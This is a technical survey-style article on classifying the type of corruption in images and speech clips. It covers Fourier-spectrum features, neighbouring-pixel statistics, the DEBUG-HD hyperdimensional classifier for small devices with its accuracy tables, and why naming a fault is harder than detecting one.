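The detectors described so far had little or no training on corrupted inputs. Capelli and colleagues also tested a detector trained extensively on them, a version of the Deep Mahalanobis Detector. It computes a Mahalanobis distance at several layers and combines the distances by logistic regression, which learns from examples how much weight to give each layer. For the test on CIFAR-100-C, they trained the regression on clean images and on images with the same kinds of corruption as the test set.

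This detector performed well at all five severities, and Capelli and colleagues treat it as an upper bound for methods that are not trained on corrupted images. On VGG16, MACS matched it without such training. The detector had an advantage only on ViT-B/16, where MACS was the best of the methods without that training.

The advantage can disappear when the detector is tested on something other than what it was trained on. Capelli and colleagues showed this with unfamiliar images, though they did not test it with corruptions. On ViT-B/16, a detector trained on photographs of scenes separated other scenes from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.99, but one trained on house numbers scored 0.03 on the same scenes. That is far worse than guessing, since the detector almost always ranked a scene as more normal than a CIFAR-100 image. A simpler version, which uses the distance at one layer and needs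 no examples, scored 0.97, so the regression's learned weights were probably at fault. The failure is not inevitable, since the detector trained on house numbers scored 0.99 on VGG16.

Inoshita and Ueno tested whether a small classifier could distinguish faces with unfamiliar corruptions from ambiguous clean ones. They trained it on several uncertainty scores, using faces with Gaussian noise, blur or a covered centre, then tested it on faces with changed brightness or pixelation. It reached an AUROC of 0.476, compared with 0.431 for disagreement alone and 0.377 for plain confidence. What it had learned carried over to the new corruptions, but an AUROC below 0.5 means it still tended to rank ambiguous clean faces as more suspicious than corrupted ones.

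A team that plans to name corruptions as well as detect them needs no extra examples to train a detector for the types on its list, because it can reuse the set that trains the corruption classifier.

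## What traces does each type of corruption leave?

A classifier can identify the type of corruption only if different types leave different traces. Most types leave a distinctive trace, mainly in the balance between coarse and fine detail. This trace is much clearer in an average over many images than in a single image.

### Why raw pixels are a poor starting point

The content of photographs varies far more than the damage does. Suppose pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.25 across photographs. The squared difference between pixels at the same position in two unrelated photographs then averages 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to both photographs raises this only to 0.138. The noisy photographs are also slightly further apart than the clean ones, so a method that compares images pixel by pixel won't group the noisy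 ones together.

If a dog in a picture moves a few pixels to the left, the pixel values along its outline change, even though the damage is the same. A good description of the damage should depend as little as possible on what the picture shows and where.

### The Fourier spectrum

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions. Wide stripes have a low frequency and make up gradual changes, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon. Narrow stripes have a high frequency and make up fine detail, such as fur. For an image x with M rows and N columns, the transform at frequency (u, v) is

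F(u, v) = Σ x(m, n) e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N)),

where the sum runs over all pixels (m, n). Each F(u, v) is a complex number. Its size, |F(u, v)|, is the amplitude, or strength, of that striped pattern, and its angle, the phase, gives the position of the stripes. At zero frequency there are no stripes, and the amplitude is simply the sum of all the pixel values, which measures overall brightness.

The amplitudes together form the amplitude spectrum. Shifting the picture sideways, so that whatever leaves one edge reappears at the other, changes only the phases. Dropping the phases therefore removes much of the information about where things are.

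### Noise, blur, contrast and pixelation

Photographs usually have much larger amplitudes at low frequencies than at high ones. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ adds Pσ² to the expected squared amplitude at every frequency of an image with P pixels. This hardly changes the large low-frequency amplitudes but can greatly increase the small high-frequency ones.

Blur weakens high frequencies. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of s pixels multiplies the amplitude at frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by exp(−2π²s²f²). With s = 1, stripes that repeat every ten pixels keep 82% of their amplitude, and stripes that repeat every two pixels keep less than 1%. Motion blur removes detail mainly along the direction of movement, so the spectrum weakens more in that direction than in others.

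Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel towards the average brightness. Halving the contrast halves every amplitude except the one at zero frequency. Pixelation removes detail finer than its blocks but adds sharp edges at regular intervals between them. With blocks four pixels wide, the amplitude of vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels is exactly zero, because the contributions of the four equal pixels in each block cancel out.

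Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured these effects on CIFAR-10-C by subtracting each clean image from its corrupted version and averaging the spectra of the differences. Gaussian noise was spread evenly across frequencies, many blurs had a large share of their energy at high frequencies, and fog and contrast changes were mostly at low ones. In a difference spectrum, detail that blur removes looks much like detail that noise adds. Contrast changes appear at low frequencies because the difference is a fainter copy of the photograph, which has most of its energy at low frequencies.

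*Degradation Frequency Curve* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also compared damaged images with clean ones, using 100 images per corruption type. Haze showed up mainly at low frequencies, rain at middle frequencies and noise at high frequencies. Strengthening the noise or darkening the image changed the height of the curve's peak but kept its overall shape similar. This is encouraging for identifying a corruption type when its severity is unknown, although a deployed system has no clean image to compare with.

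Damage is harder to isolate without a clean image for comparison. *LensBridge* (2026), on correcting lens defects, notes that the amplitudes of a single image depend on both its content and its damage. A photograph of a smooth wall, for example, has little fine detail even in perfect focus. The paper also notes that averaging over many images reduces the influence of content.

The amplitude spectrum also doesn't capture everything about a corruption, because two corruptions can have the same average spectrum and still affect a network quite differently. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images containing random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. Its accuracy on the most severe fog was 46%, compared with 74% for a network without that training.

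### A classifier that reads the spectrum

Rezaei and Norouzzadeh (2023), in *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness*, built a corruption classifier that uses the spectrum of a single image. They wanted it to select a repair for the base model, but it also works as a diagnosis on its own. It has five steps:

1. Compute the amplitudes |F(x)| and drop the phases, which helped little in identifying the type.
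2. Divide each amplitude by ε, the average amplitude of clean images at that frequency.
3. Add 1 and take the logarithm, which gives log(|F(x)|/ε + 1).
4. Keep half of the spectrum. Pixel values are real numbers, so the amplitude at (−u, −v) always equals the one at (u, v), and the other half is a copy.
5. Pass the result to a network with three fully connected layers, whose 16 outputs stand for 15 corruption types and "clean".

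This example shows what the second and third steps do. A 32×32 image has an amplitude of 100 for stripes that fit once across it and 0.5 for the narrowest possible stripes, and we assume these are also the clean averages. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, and the blur has a standard deviation of one pixel.

| Damage | Amplitude, wide stripes | Amplitude, narrow stripes | Normalized, wide | Normalized, narrow |
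|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 2.6 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 98 | 0.004 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Half the contrast | 50 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Without the division, the low frequencies would dominate training just because their values are larger, and the network would largely miss the narrow stripes. With the division, a clean image has values near 0.69 everywhere, and each kind of damage changes those values differently.

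The logarithm compresses the amplitudes, which can differ by several orders of magnitude between corruptions and would otherwise make training unstable. Functions that keep all values below a fixed limit, such as tanh, also compress large values, but they map a 20-fold increase and a 2,000-fold increase to practically the same value, while the logarithm maps them to 3.0 and 7.6. Rescaling the spectrum to range from 0 to 1 hides small differences, and Rezaei and Norouzzadeh found that it performs poorly.

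Adding 1 keeps the logarithm from approaching minus infinity where the amplitude is close to zero. But it also confines every loss of detail to values between 0 and 0.69, while gains have no upper limit, so the transformation leaves less room for differences between blurs than between strong noises.

The network uses fully connected layers because position in a spectrum represents frequency, so a bright patch near the centre means something different from the same patch near the edge. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, which suits photographs, where a dog's ear can appear anywhere.

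Rezaei and Norouzzadeh trained the network on only 100 images for each combination of type and severity, or 7,500 corrupted images, plus clean ones. It identified the correct class for 49.21% of the remaining images on CIFAR-10-C and 65.88% on ImageNet-C. Random guessing among 16 equally common classes would be right 6.25% of the time. ImageNet-C may be easier partly because its images are larger. After cropping to 224×224, each has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image, so the same damage shows up at many more frequencies.

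### Pixels still contain the information

The same kind of network scored only 7.64% and 6.32% when Rezaei and Norouzzadeh gave it pixels. The pixels contain the information, since the spectrum is computed from them, but a small, fully connected network couldn't learn to extract it from 7,500 examples. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh report that convolutional networks did not do well on pixels either, but they used the same small training set.

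With more data and fewer types, a convolutional network can identify the type without error. *Simultaneous Neural Optimal Transport* (2026), a paper on image restoration, trained a compact network on 410,245 face photographs, each 64×64 pixels and damaged in one of five ways: JPEG compression, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, or shrinking and re-enlarging by either a bicubic or a bilinear method. The network classified all 20,259 test images correctly. This was much easier than telling 15 types apart, because faces resemble one another and each type had a single fixed strength.

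That fixed strength mattered for shrinking. The training images had been shrunk by a factor of 4, and when the factor changed to 3 or 5, accuracy on the two kinds of shrinking fell to almost zero. The network labelled most of the bilinear images as JPEG and most of the bicubic ones as blur. It remained almost perfect when the strength of the compression, blur or noise changed slightly. Shrinking was probably different because shrinking and enlarging an image leaves a regular pattern whose spacing depends on the factor, and the network had learned only one spacing.

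### Comparing neighbouring pixels

Subtracting neighbouring pixels, like taking the Fourier transform, can suppress the content of an image. Neighbours in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so most of the content cancels, but independent noise does not. For example, if two neighbours have true values of 0.62 and 0.63, their true difference is only 0.01, but independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 in each pixel gives the measured difference a standard deviation of 0.11.

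*Blind Denoiser Selection Without Noise Identification* (2026) summarises such differences in 13 statistics. Some describe how concentrated the spectrum is and whether it has a preferred direction, but not the exact frequency, so a regular interference pattern gets a similar description when its stripes become slightly wider.

A co-occurrence matrix keeps more detail about neighbouring pixels. Its entry M(i, j) counts how often a pixel with grey level i has a pixel with grey level j at a chosen distance and direction from it. In a clean photograph, most pairs have similar levels, so the counts cluster near the diagonal, where i = j. Noise spreads the counts away from the diagonal, blur pulls them closer to it, and lower contrast squeezes them into a smaller part of the matrix.

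Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Degradation Discrimination and Generation for Universal Image Restoration*, averaged these matrices over several distances and directions and compared the result with other descriptions. They used 256×256 crops with haze, low light, snow, Gaussian noise or pepper noise (scattered black pixels). For every description, the same simple classifier identified the corruption by a vote among the most similar labelled examples. A second test was to distinguish five strengths of Gaussian noise. Guessing would give 20% accuracy in both tests.

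| Description of the image | Type accuracy | Noise-strength accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 51.44% | 20.00% |
| Sobel filter (brightness gradients) | 40.80% | 23.33% |
| Fourier spectrum | 65.80% | 30.83% |
| Laplace filter (each pixel against its neighbours) | 83.05% | 20.83% |
| Co-occurrence matrices | 97.13% | 74.17% |

The type accuracies are probably too high. The haze, low-light, snow and noisy images each came from a different collection, so the classifier could partly recognise the collection instead of the damage. This may explain how raw pixels reached 51%. The noise-strength test avoids this problem because all its images came from one collection, and raw pixels did no better than guessing on that test. This version of the co-occurrence matrices also does not detect colour shifts or changes in the geometry of the whole image.

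### Naming damage in order to restore images

Image restoration researchers have a practical reason to classify damage, because a single network that removes haze, noise and blur has to treat each differently. Such a network learns to distinguish them even without being trained to. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this with four network designs in *Universal Image Restoration Pre-training via Degradation Classification*. They classified the damage by comparing the features just before each network's output with those of labelled examples.

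The first test used 128×128 crops with haze, rain, noise, motion blur or low light. Before any training, the networks' features gave accuracies of 52% to 71%. After the networks were trained to remove haze, rain and Gaussian noise, accuracies rose to between 94% and 97%, even though that training did not include motion blur or low light.

Each type again came from a different collection, so Hu and colleagues repeated the test with every type made from the same clean photographs. This time the types were shrinking, blur, noise, JPEG compression and low light. Accuracy fell to between 33% and 40% for untrained networks and between 79% and 85% for trained ones. The change of types may explain some of the drop, but the drop suggests that differences between collections can inflate accuracy considerably. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because every type starts from the same photographs.

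Corruption types can also be grouped by the available remedies. *Degradation-Aware Image Enhancement via Vision-Language Classification* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that processes both images and text to sort photographs into four groups. One group combines noise, blur and JPEG compression because a single restoration model handles all three. The others are reflections, motion blur and no visible damage. An engineer would learn less about what had gone wrong with the camera from these broad groups than from narrower ones.

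Knowing the type of damage can help a program predict how good a picture looks to people, a task called image quality assessment. *DR.Experts* (2026) gets this information from DA-CLIP, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP with an added component trained to recognise damage. *DistortBench* (2026) is a test of naming the damage, with 27 types at five levels. Most of the types come from KADID-10k, an image-quality collection whose designers chose the levels so that visible quality would fall in roughly even steps. But the mildest Gaussian blur has a standard deviation of 0.1. If that is in pixels, the blur leaves a digital image practically unchanged, just as a shelf filter with almost zero gain does to an audio clip.

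### Why early layers keep more of the trace

A corruption classifier can also use the base model's internal features, which the device computes anyway. The choice of layer matters because each layer works only from the output of earlier ones, so once information about the corruption is lost, later layers cannot recover it.

The first layers of an image classifier apply small filters that respond to edges and fine texture, much like the neighbour comparisons above. Noise and blur change these responses directly. Later layers combine them into features that help to separate dogs from cats, and training doesn't require those features to record how sharp the image was. Developers often train the network to ignore such properties by varying the crop or colours of training images while keeping the label the same. Many networks also average their last features over the whole image, which removes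 local detail.

In the smart-glasses experiments in *No Frames, Just Frequencies* (Corti, Becker and Saukh, 2026), first-layer statistics were a better basis for choosing a correction than the features just before the output, which fits this account. In restoration networks, however, late features can still reveal the type of damage, as Hu and colleagues found, because the network needs that information to remove the damage.

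The late layers of an ordinary classifier keep some trace of corruption, since corruption can change the classifier's answers. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, followed images through all the layers of several networks and found that the paths of clean and corrupted images became easier to tell apart as severity rose. However, they measured only whether an image was corrupted, not which type of corruption it had, and two types could move the features equally far from the clean path.

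Preprocessing can remove some of the trace before an image reaches the model's first layer. Corti and colleagues found that the high-frequency trace of shot noise faded as they shrank the images, while changes in brightness and contrast remained visible. *UniRestorer++* (2026) describes a similar risk when a system resizes or crops a large photograph and then summarises it in a single CLIP description. Its method estimates the type and strength of damage separately for each part of the image. To train it, the researchers pasted together pieces of differently damaged images, so they knew the correct label at every pixel.

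## How accurately can a small classifier name the type?

A classifier of about 10 kilobytes can correctly name the corruption type for 68% of severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 78% of Tiny ImageNet images and 45% of speech clips. These figures come from DEBUG-HD, which Ghanathe and Wilton presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024.

The researchers first tried a small, ordinary two-layer neural network. It identified the 19 CIFAR-10-C corruption types well, but even with 8 bits per weight it used nearly twice the resources of the base model it was supposed to help. They therefore switched to hyperdimensional computing (HDC), which can work with single bits.

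### Hyperdimensional computing

HDC turns the features of an input into a long vector, called a hypervector, and compares it with one stored hypervector per class. In the binary version, every entry is +1 or −1. Hypervectors traditionally have more than 10,000 entries, but four are enough to show the steps.

Suppose each image has three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the task is to tell noise from blur. The projection combines the features in four fixed ways:

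- h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − x₃
- h₃ = x₁ − x₂ + x₃
- h₄ = x₁ − x₂ − x₃

Only the signs of the results go into the hypervector.

| Image | Features | After projection | Hypervector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 1 | 3, 1, −1 | 3, 5, 1, 3 | + + + + |
| Noise 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 5, 1, 1, −3 | + + + − |
| Noise 3 | 2, −1, 2 | 3, −1, 5, 1 | + − + + |
| Blur 1 | −2, 1, 0 | −1, −1, −3, −3 | − − − − |
| Blur 2 | −1, 2, 0 | 1, 1, −3, −3 | + + − − |
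| Blur 3 | −2, −1, 2 | −1, −5, 1, −3 | − − + − |
| New image | 1, 2, −2 | 1, 5, −3, 1 | + + − + |

Training means adding up the hypervectors of each class. The three noise vectors sum to (3, 1, 3, 1), which has the signs + + + +, and the three blur vectors sum to (−1, −1, −1, −3), which has the signs − − − −. The new image's vector differs from the noise signs in one place and from the blur signs in three, so the classifier labels the image "noise". The number of differing places is called the Hamming distance, and a processor can count it with very little computation.

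Conventional HDC uses random plus and minus signs in the projection, which works well only with many dimensions. Suppose that, with unlimited dimensions, an image's vector would differ from the vector of its true type in 25% of places and from that of a similar type in 28%. With D random dimensions, the measured share of differing places has a standard deviation of about √(0.25 × 0.75/D). That is 0.4 percentage points for 10,000 dimensions but 2.5 points for 300, nearly as large as the 3-point difference between the two types.

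Small devices rarely have room for 10,000 dimensions. Projecting 256 features to that many takes 2.56 million signs, or 320 kilobytes at one bit each. The smaller of the two microcontrollers that Ghanathe and Wilton used in *QUTE* has 256 kilobytes of permanent storage, which must also hold the base model. With 300 dimensions, the same projection takes 9.6 kilobytes.

### A projection learned from a neural network

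DEBUG-HD keeps the number of dimensions low and chooses the projection by training instead of at random. Ghanathe and Wilton noticed that a two-layer neural network has much the same structure as an HDC classifier. Its first layer multiplies the features by a matrix, as the HDC projection does, and its second layer computes a score for each class. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a two-layer network to name the corruption type, with as many hidden units as the hypervector will have entries.
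2. Discard the second layer and replace every weight in the first with its sign, so that 0.8 becomes +1 and −0.1 becomes −1.
3. Use these signs as the projection, and convert all the training examples to hypervectors.
4. Add up the hypervectors for each type, as in ordinary HDC.

The second step loses information because a weight of −0.1 now counts as much as one of 0.8. But the signs still come from a network that learned which combinations of features separate the types.

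In an ordinary network, the first layer also adds a constant to each hidden value (a bias) and then applies a nonlinear function. Ghanathe and Wilton left both out because they found that including them made the resulting projection worse. A network trained with them can rely on them to separate the types, but neither is carried over to HDC.

With the learned projection, accuracy was higher than with plain HDC, which Ghanathe and Wilton call "Vanilla", by 26 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 7 on Tiny-ImageNet-C and 10 on speech. Both methods build their class vectors in a single pass over the training data.

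### What the classifier receives

DEBUG-HD takes its input from one intermediate layer of the base model rather than from the image or spectrogram, which saves memory. A projection from the 12,288 values of a Tiny ImageNet image to 400 dimensions would take 614 kilobytes, but one from 192 intermediate features takes less than 10.

| Benchmark | Base model | Layer used | Features | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
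| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-8 | After the last of 3 residual stacks | 256 | 300 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | MobileNetV2 | After block 5 of 17 | 192 | 400 |
| Corrupted Speech Commands | 4-layer DSCNN | After the first depthwise layer | 128 | 300 |

Ghanathe and Wilton chose the layer by training a plain HDC classifier on each candidate layer's output and keeping the layer that gave the highest accuracy. MobileNetV2 has many more layers, so they used a binary search to narrow the choice.

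The best layers for Tiny ImageNet and speech were fairly early, as one would expect if later layers discard traces of the corruption. But on CIFAR-10 the best was the last stack, perhaps because ResNet-8 is so shallow that even its last stack keeps much of the trace. The search used only random projections, so a different layer might have been best for the learned projection.

All corrupted images have severity 5, "clean" is not a possible answer, and the classifier starts only after the base model's accuracy drops by three standard deviations.

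In *QUTE*, the source of this rule, Ghanathe and Wilton used the true accuracy, which a live device can't calculate, only to judge whether an alarm was justified. The monitor tracked the base model's average confidence over 100 inputs and raised an alarm when this fell below a threshold. On corrupted speech, the best version reached an AUPR of only 0.61, so a real device would sometimes start the diagnosis on clean inputs and sometimes fail to start it when it was needed.

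Even a monitor with access to the labels would take time to react. One ResNet in *QUTE* classified 87% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 27% of corrupted ones. If its errors are independent, the alarm threshold is about 77%, and accuracy over the window falls to that level after about 17 corrupted images. The delay is short for a lasting fault such as a dirty lens, but a brief fault could end before the diagnosis begins.

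### Accuracy on the three benchmarks

Ghanathe and Wilton compared DEBUG-HD with plain HDC, five other binary HDC methods, three HDC methods that use real numbers instead of signs, and a conventional two-layer network.

| Top-1 accuracy | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HDC | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Best of the other five binary methods | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| DEBUG-HD | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
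| Best real-valued HDC method | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Conventional network | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

DEBUG-HD beat the best earlier binary method by 23 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 3 on Tiny-ImageNet-C and 10 on speech. The average is 12 points, which matches the "12%" in the paper's main text. The abstract's figure of 27% is probably relative, since the relative gains on the three benchmarks average about 28%. CIFAR-10-C accounts for most of the improvement by either measure.

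Several of the more elaborate binary methods did worse than plain HDC. They make repeated passes over the training data to correct their class vectors, and some also replace the least useful dimensions. With only 300 or 400 dimensions, each replacement lowers accuracy, and the next pass barely recovers the loss. These methods also train with real-valued class vectors but keep only the signs of the values for classification, which lowers accuracy more when there are few dimensions.

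The learned projection matters much less when there is more memory. With 2,000 dimensions on Tiny-ImageNet-C, DEBUG-HD reached 0.84 and AdaptHD, one of the earlier binary methods, reached 0.83. But on speech, plain HDC with 1,000 dimensions reached only 0.39, still below DEBUG-HD with 300.

DEBUG-HD's accuracy rises as follows when it may name more than one type:

| DEBUG-HD | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | Speech |
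|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Top-2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Top-3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

For images, an engineer could usually narrow 15 or 19 possible causes down to three. When the classifier's first answer is wrong on CIFAR-10-C, its second is right 56% of the time. On speech, the second answer is right in only 24% of such cases. That is better than the 9% expected from picking one of the remaining 11 effects at random, but the classifier's answers often give little indication of what happened to the clip.

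### Correcting for chance

The three benchmarks have different numbers of corruption types, and guessing is easier with fewer. To correct for this, suppose that a classifier knows the answer for a share q of the inputs and guesses evenly among all K types for the rest. Its accuracy is then a = q + (1 − q)/K, and solving for q gives

q = (a − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K).

A classifier that guesses at random has q = 0, and a perfect one has q = 1. For DEBUG-HD on CIFAR-10-C, q = (0.68 − 1/19)/(1 − 1/19) ≈ 0.66. For top-3 accuracy, 3/K replaces 1/K in the formula because a random guess is right with probability 3/K.

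| Corrected for chance | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEBUG-HD, top-1 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Conventional network, top-1 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| DEBUG-HD, top-3 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

The speech figures assume 12 types. Using the stated count of 11 would change them very little.

With this many types, correcting for chance makes little difference to top-1 accuracy, and the order of the benchmarks stays the same. Speech has the fewest types, so the number of types does not explain its low result. The correction matters more for the top-3 result on speech, which is 0.67, because three random guesses out of 12 would score 0.25.

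The formula treats all wrong answers as equally likely and equally bad. In practice, some errors are more common than others, and some do less harm. For example, a repair program that mistakes one type of blur for another may still choose a suitable remedy.

### How much of the error is due to limited memory?

The conventional network is less restricted than DEBUG-HD and makes fewer errors. The difference between their error rates is a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by fitting the classifier into a few kilobytes.

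| | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEBUG-HD's error rate | 32% | 22% | 55% |
| Reduction with the conventional network | 17 points | 12 points | 9 points |
| Remaining error rate | 15% | 10% | 46% |

The larger classifier removes slightly more than half of the errors on images but only about a sixth on speech, so giving it more memory would do little to make the audio diagnosis reliable.

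Much of the accuracy lost on images seems to come from using signs instead of real numbers. The best real-valued HDC method recovers 10 of the 17 points lost on CIFAR-10-C and 11 of the 12 lost on Tiny-ImageNet-C. But a 32-bit number takes 32 times as much memory as a sign, which cancels the memory savings that make signs useful on a small device.

The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, a linear classifier, which computes each type's score as a weighted sum of the features. The network that supplies DEBUG-HD's projection is already equivalent to one, because it has no biases or nonlinear function between its layers, so its two matrices could be multiplied into a single matrix. With 256 features and 19 types, a linear classifier needs 4,864 weights, or just under 5 kilobytes at 8 bits each. DEBUG-HD needs 76,800 signs for its projection and 5,700 for its class vectors, about 10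 kilobytes in total.

Ghanathe and Wilton don't report the accuracy of a linear classifier or specify whether the conventional network in their table has a nonlinear function. If it doesn't, a linear classifier could match the network's accuracy of 0.85 on CIFAR-10-C with half of DEBUG-HD's memory. If it does, a linear classifier might do better or worse than DEBUG-HD. Until someone tests a linear classifier, the 17-point gap measures how much accuracy DEBUG-HD gives up, which may be more than a small memory requires.

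The conventional network's accuracy is not a hard limit either, because it receives the same intermediate features as DEBUG-HD and can't use anything the base model has already discarded. Ghanathe and Wilton attribute the low speech accuracy to this loss and to the similarity of many of the audio effects. Clips that an effect barely changed may also contribute. Training the same network directly on the spectrograms would help separate these explanations. If accuracy rose far above 0.54, the information lost by the intermediate layer would be the main cause.

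Ghanathe and Wilton note that, besides memory, HDC often needs specialised parallel hardware, such as a programmable chip, to reach its full efficiency. The benchmark with the best accuracy, MobileNetV2 on Tiny ImageNet, exceeds the limits of typical small devices, as they acknowledge in *QUTE*. On very small base models, by contrast, DEBUG-HD adds a large overhead relative to the model.

### Details that could change the figures

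It is unclear whether the accuracies cover all corrupted inputs or only those that arrived after an alarm. Some corruptions may not reduce the base model's accuracy enough to set off the alarm, even at severity 5. If the test left those out, the classifier had fewer types to distinguish than the benchmark contains, and the accuracies don't measure how well it recognises the missing ones.

The training and test data may also share photographs, since the paper doesn't specify how it divided them.

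Ghanathe and Wilton appear to have chosen the layer and measured the final accuracy on the same held-out data, which favours a layer that happened to do well on those examples. The effect is probably small, because ResNet-8 and the speech model offer only a few layers to choose from and each benchmark has many images or clips.

Someone repeating the experiment would also need to know how the layer's output was reduced to the 256 numbers that the classifier receives. The last stack of a standard ResNet-8 produces 64 grids of 8×8 values, or 4,096 numbers. Averaging over blocks of neighbouring values could reduce these to 256, but it could remove some of the fine detail that distinguishes one corruption from another.

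The results give one accuracy per method, with no range over repeated runs. The 3-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet-C could therefore be due to chance in a single training run, though the 23-point lead on CIFAR-10-C is unlikely to be.

### Other results since 2024

No later study seems to have published an accuracy for naming the type on any of these three benchmarks, although such a figure could easily be missed in a paper on another subject. For example, Rezaei and Norouzzadeh's earlier 49% on CIFAR-10-C came from a paper on repairing the base model. That figure is not directly comparable with DEBUG-HD's 68%, because their classifier had to handle all five severities and also recognise clean images.

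Newer work on the same data is mostly about detection. *TCUQ* (2025), a monitoring method for small devices, uses all 95 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, but only to detect drops in accuracy. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) classifies the kind of change, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data. But its categories include flipped images, deliberate attacks and pictures of butterflies, so the task is quite different from telling 19 corruptions apart.

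*DECOHD* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reduces the memory HDC needs by building the class vectors from a small set of shared components, while keeping the full number of dimensions. On four tasks, including recognising spoken letters and physical activities, its accuracy was on average only 0.1 to 0.15% lower than that of a full-size HDC classifier, and 5.7% lower in the worst case.

They did not test it on corruptions, and it would probably save little memory in DEBUG-HD, where the class vectors take up only 7% of the memory on CIFAR-10-C and the projection takes up the rest. Shrinking the projection would require fewer input features, fewer dimensions or a pattern of signs that the device can generate when needed. The device could regenerate a random projection from a short seed, but not a learned one.

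## Why is naming the type harder than noticing a fault?

Naming the type of corruption is at least as hard as detecting corruption when "clean" is one of the possible answers. A system that names the type correctly can also detect corruption, because any answer other than "clean" means the input is corrupted. A detector can't name the type, because its output only indicates whether the input is corrupted. If "clean" isn't a possible answer, naming can be easier than detection.

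### Merging the answers

Number the possible states of an input from 0 to K, with 0 for clean and the rest for the K corruption types. To turn an identifier into a detector, replace each of its answers from 1 to K with "corrupted". Wherever the identifier was right, the detector is right too. If the identifier called a corrupted input clean, or a clean one corrupted, the detector repeats the error. But if it mistook one type for another, the merged answer is "corrupted", which is correct. So

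P(detector wrong) = P(identifier wrong) − P(identifier confuses two types).

Any identifier that can answer "clean" becomes a detector if all its corruption types are merged into a single answer, "corrupted". Merging never adds errors, and it removes those where the identifier noticed a fault but named the wrong type. The best possible detector does at least as well as the best identifier with its answers merged, so it errs no more often than the best identifier on the same inputs.

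Control engineers, who look for faults in machines by analysing sensor readings, call naming a fault "isolating" it. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) treats the ability to detect every fault as a necessary condition for isolating them.

The argument does not guarantee that a separately trained detector will beat a merged identifier, because training rarely finds the best possible model. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, compared the two approaches on ordinary image classes. They trained some networks to separate two broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, and others to name each class. For the second set, they added up the class probabilities within each group.

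They also showed that a network's training loss on the individual classes is the sum of two parts, one for choosing the wrong group and one for choosing the wrong class within the group. Suppose an image has Gaussian blur, and a network gives "clean" a probability of 0.1, "defocus blur" 0.5 and "Gaussian blur" 0.4. The loss for naming the corruption is −log₂ 0.4 = 1.32 bits. Detection accounts for −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits, and the other 1.17 bits come from uncertainty about which blur it is.

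In small networks, learning the individual classes within each group tended to help when training data were scarce and to hurt when they were plentiful. It helped most when each group mixed dissimilar classes, such as cats with trucks. Separate labels for noise and blur might likewise help a corruption detector, because the two differ from clean images in opposite directions, but learning to tell two similar blurs apart could waste a small network's capacity.

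### An example with two similar blurs

Suppose a program gives each image a single score for how much fine detail is missing. The scores average 0 for clean images, 4 for defocus blur and 4.5 for Gaussian blur, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Half the images are clean, and the rest are split evenly between the two blurs.

A detector with a threshold near 2 gets about 2% of the images wrong. The best threshold for telling the blurs apart is 4.25, halfway between their averages. That is a quarter of a standard deviation from either average, so even someone who knows that an image is blurred names the wrong blur 40% of the time.

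An identifier that chooses among all three answers would, on average, produce these results for 10,000 images:

| True state | Called clean | Called defocus | Called Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (5,000) | 4,926 | 74 | 0 |
| Defocus blur (2,500) | 85 | 1,412 | 1,003 |
| Gaussian blur (2,500) | 25 | 978 | 1,497 |

It makes 2,165 errors, or about 22%. Merging the two blur answers removes the 1,981 confusions between them and leaves 184 errors, or 1.8%.

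A better identifier can't do much about this if it has only the same number to work with. It would need more images, or another measurement on which the two blurs differ more.

### Averaging over several frames

If a camera's blur stays the same over many frames, a program can average the measurements. With n independent frames, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√n, and the gap between the two blurs remains 0.5.

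| Independent frames | Standard deviation of the average | Error in naming the blur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.6% |

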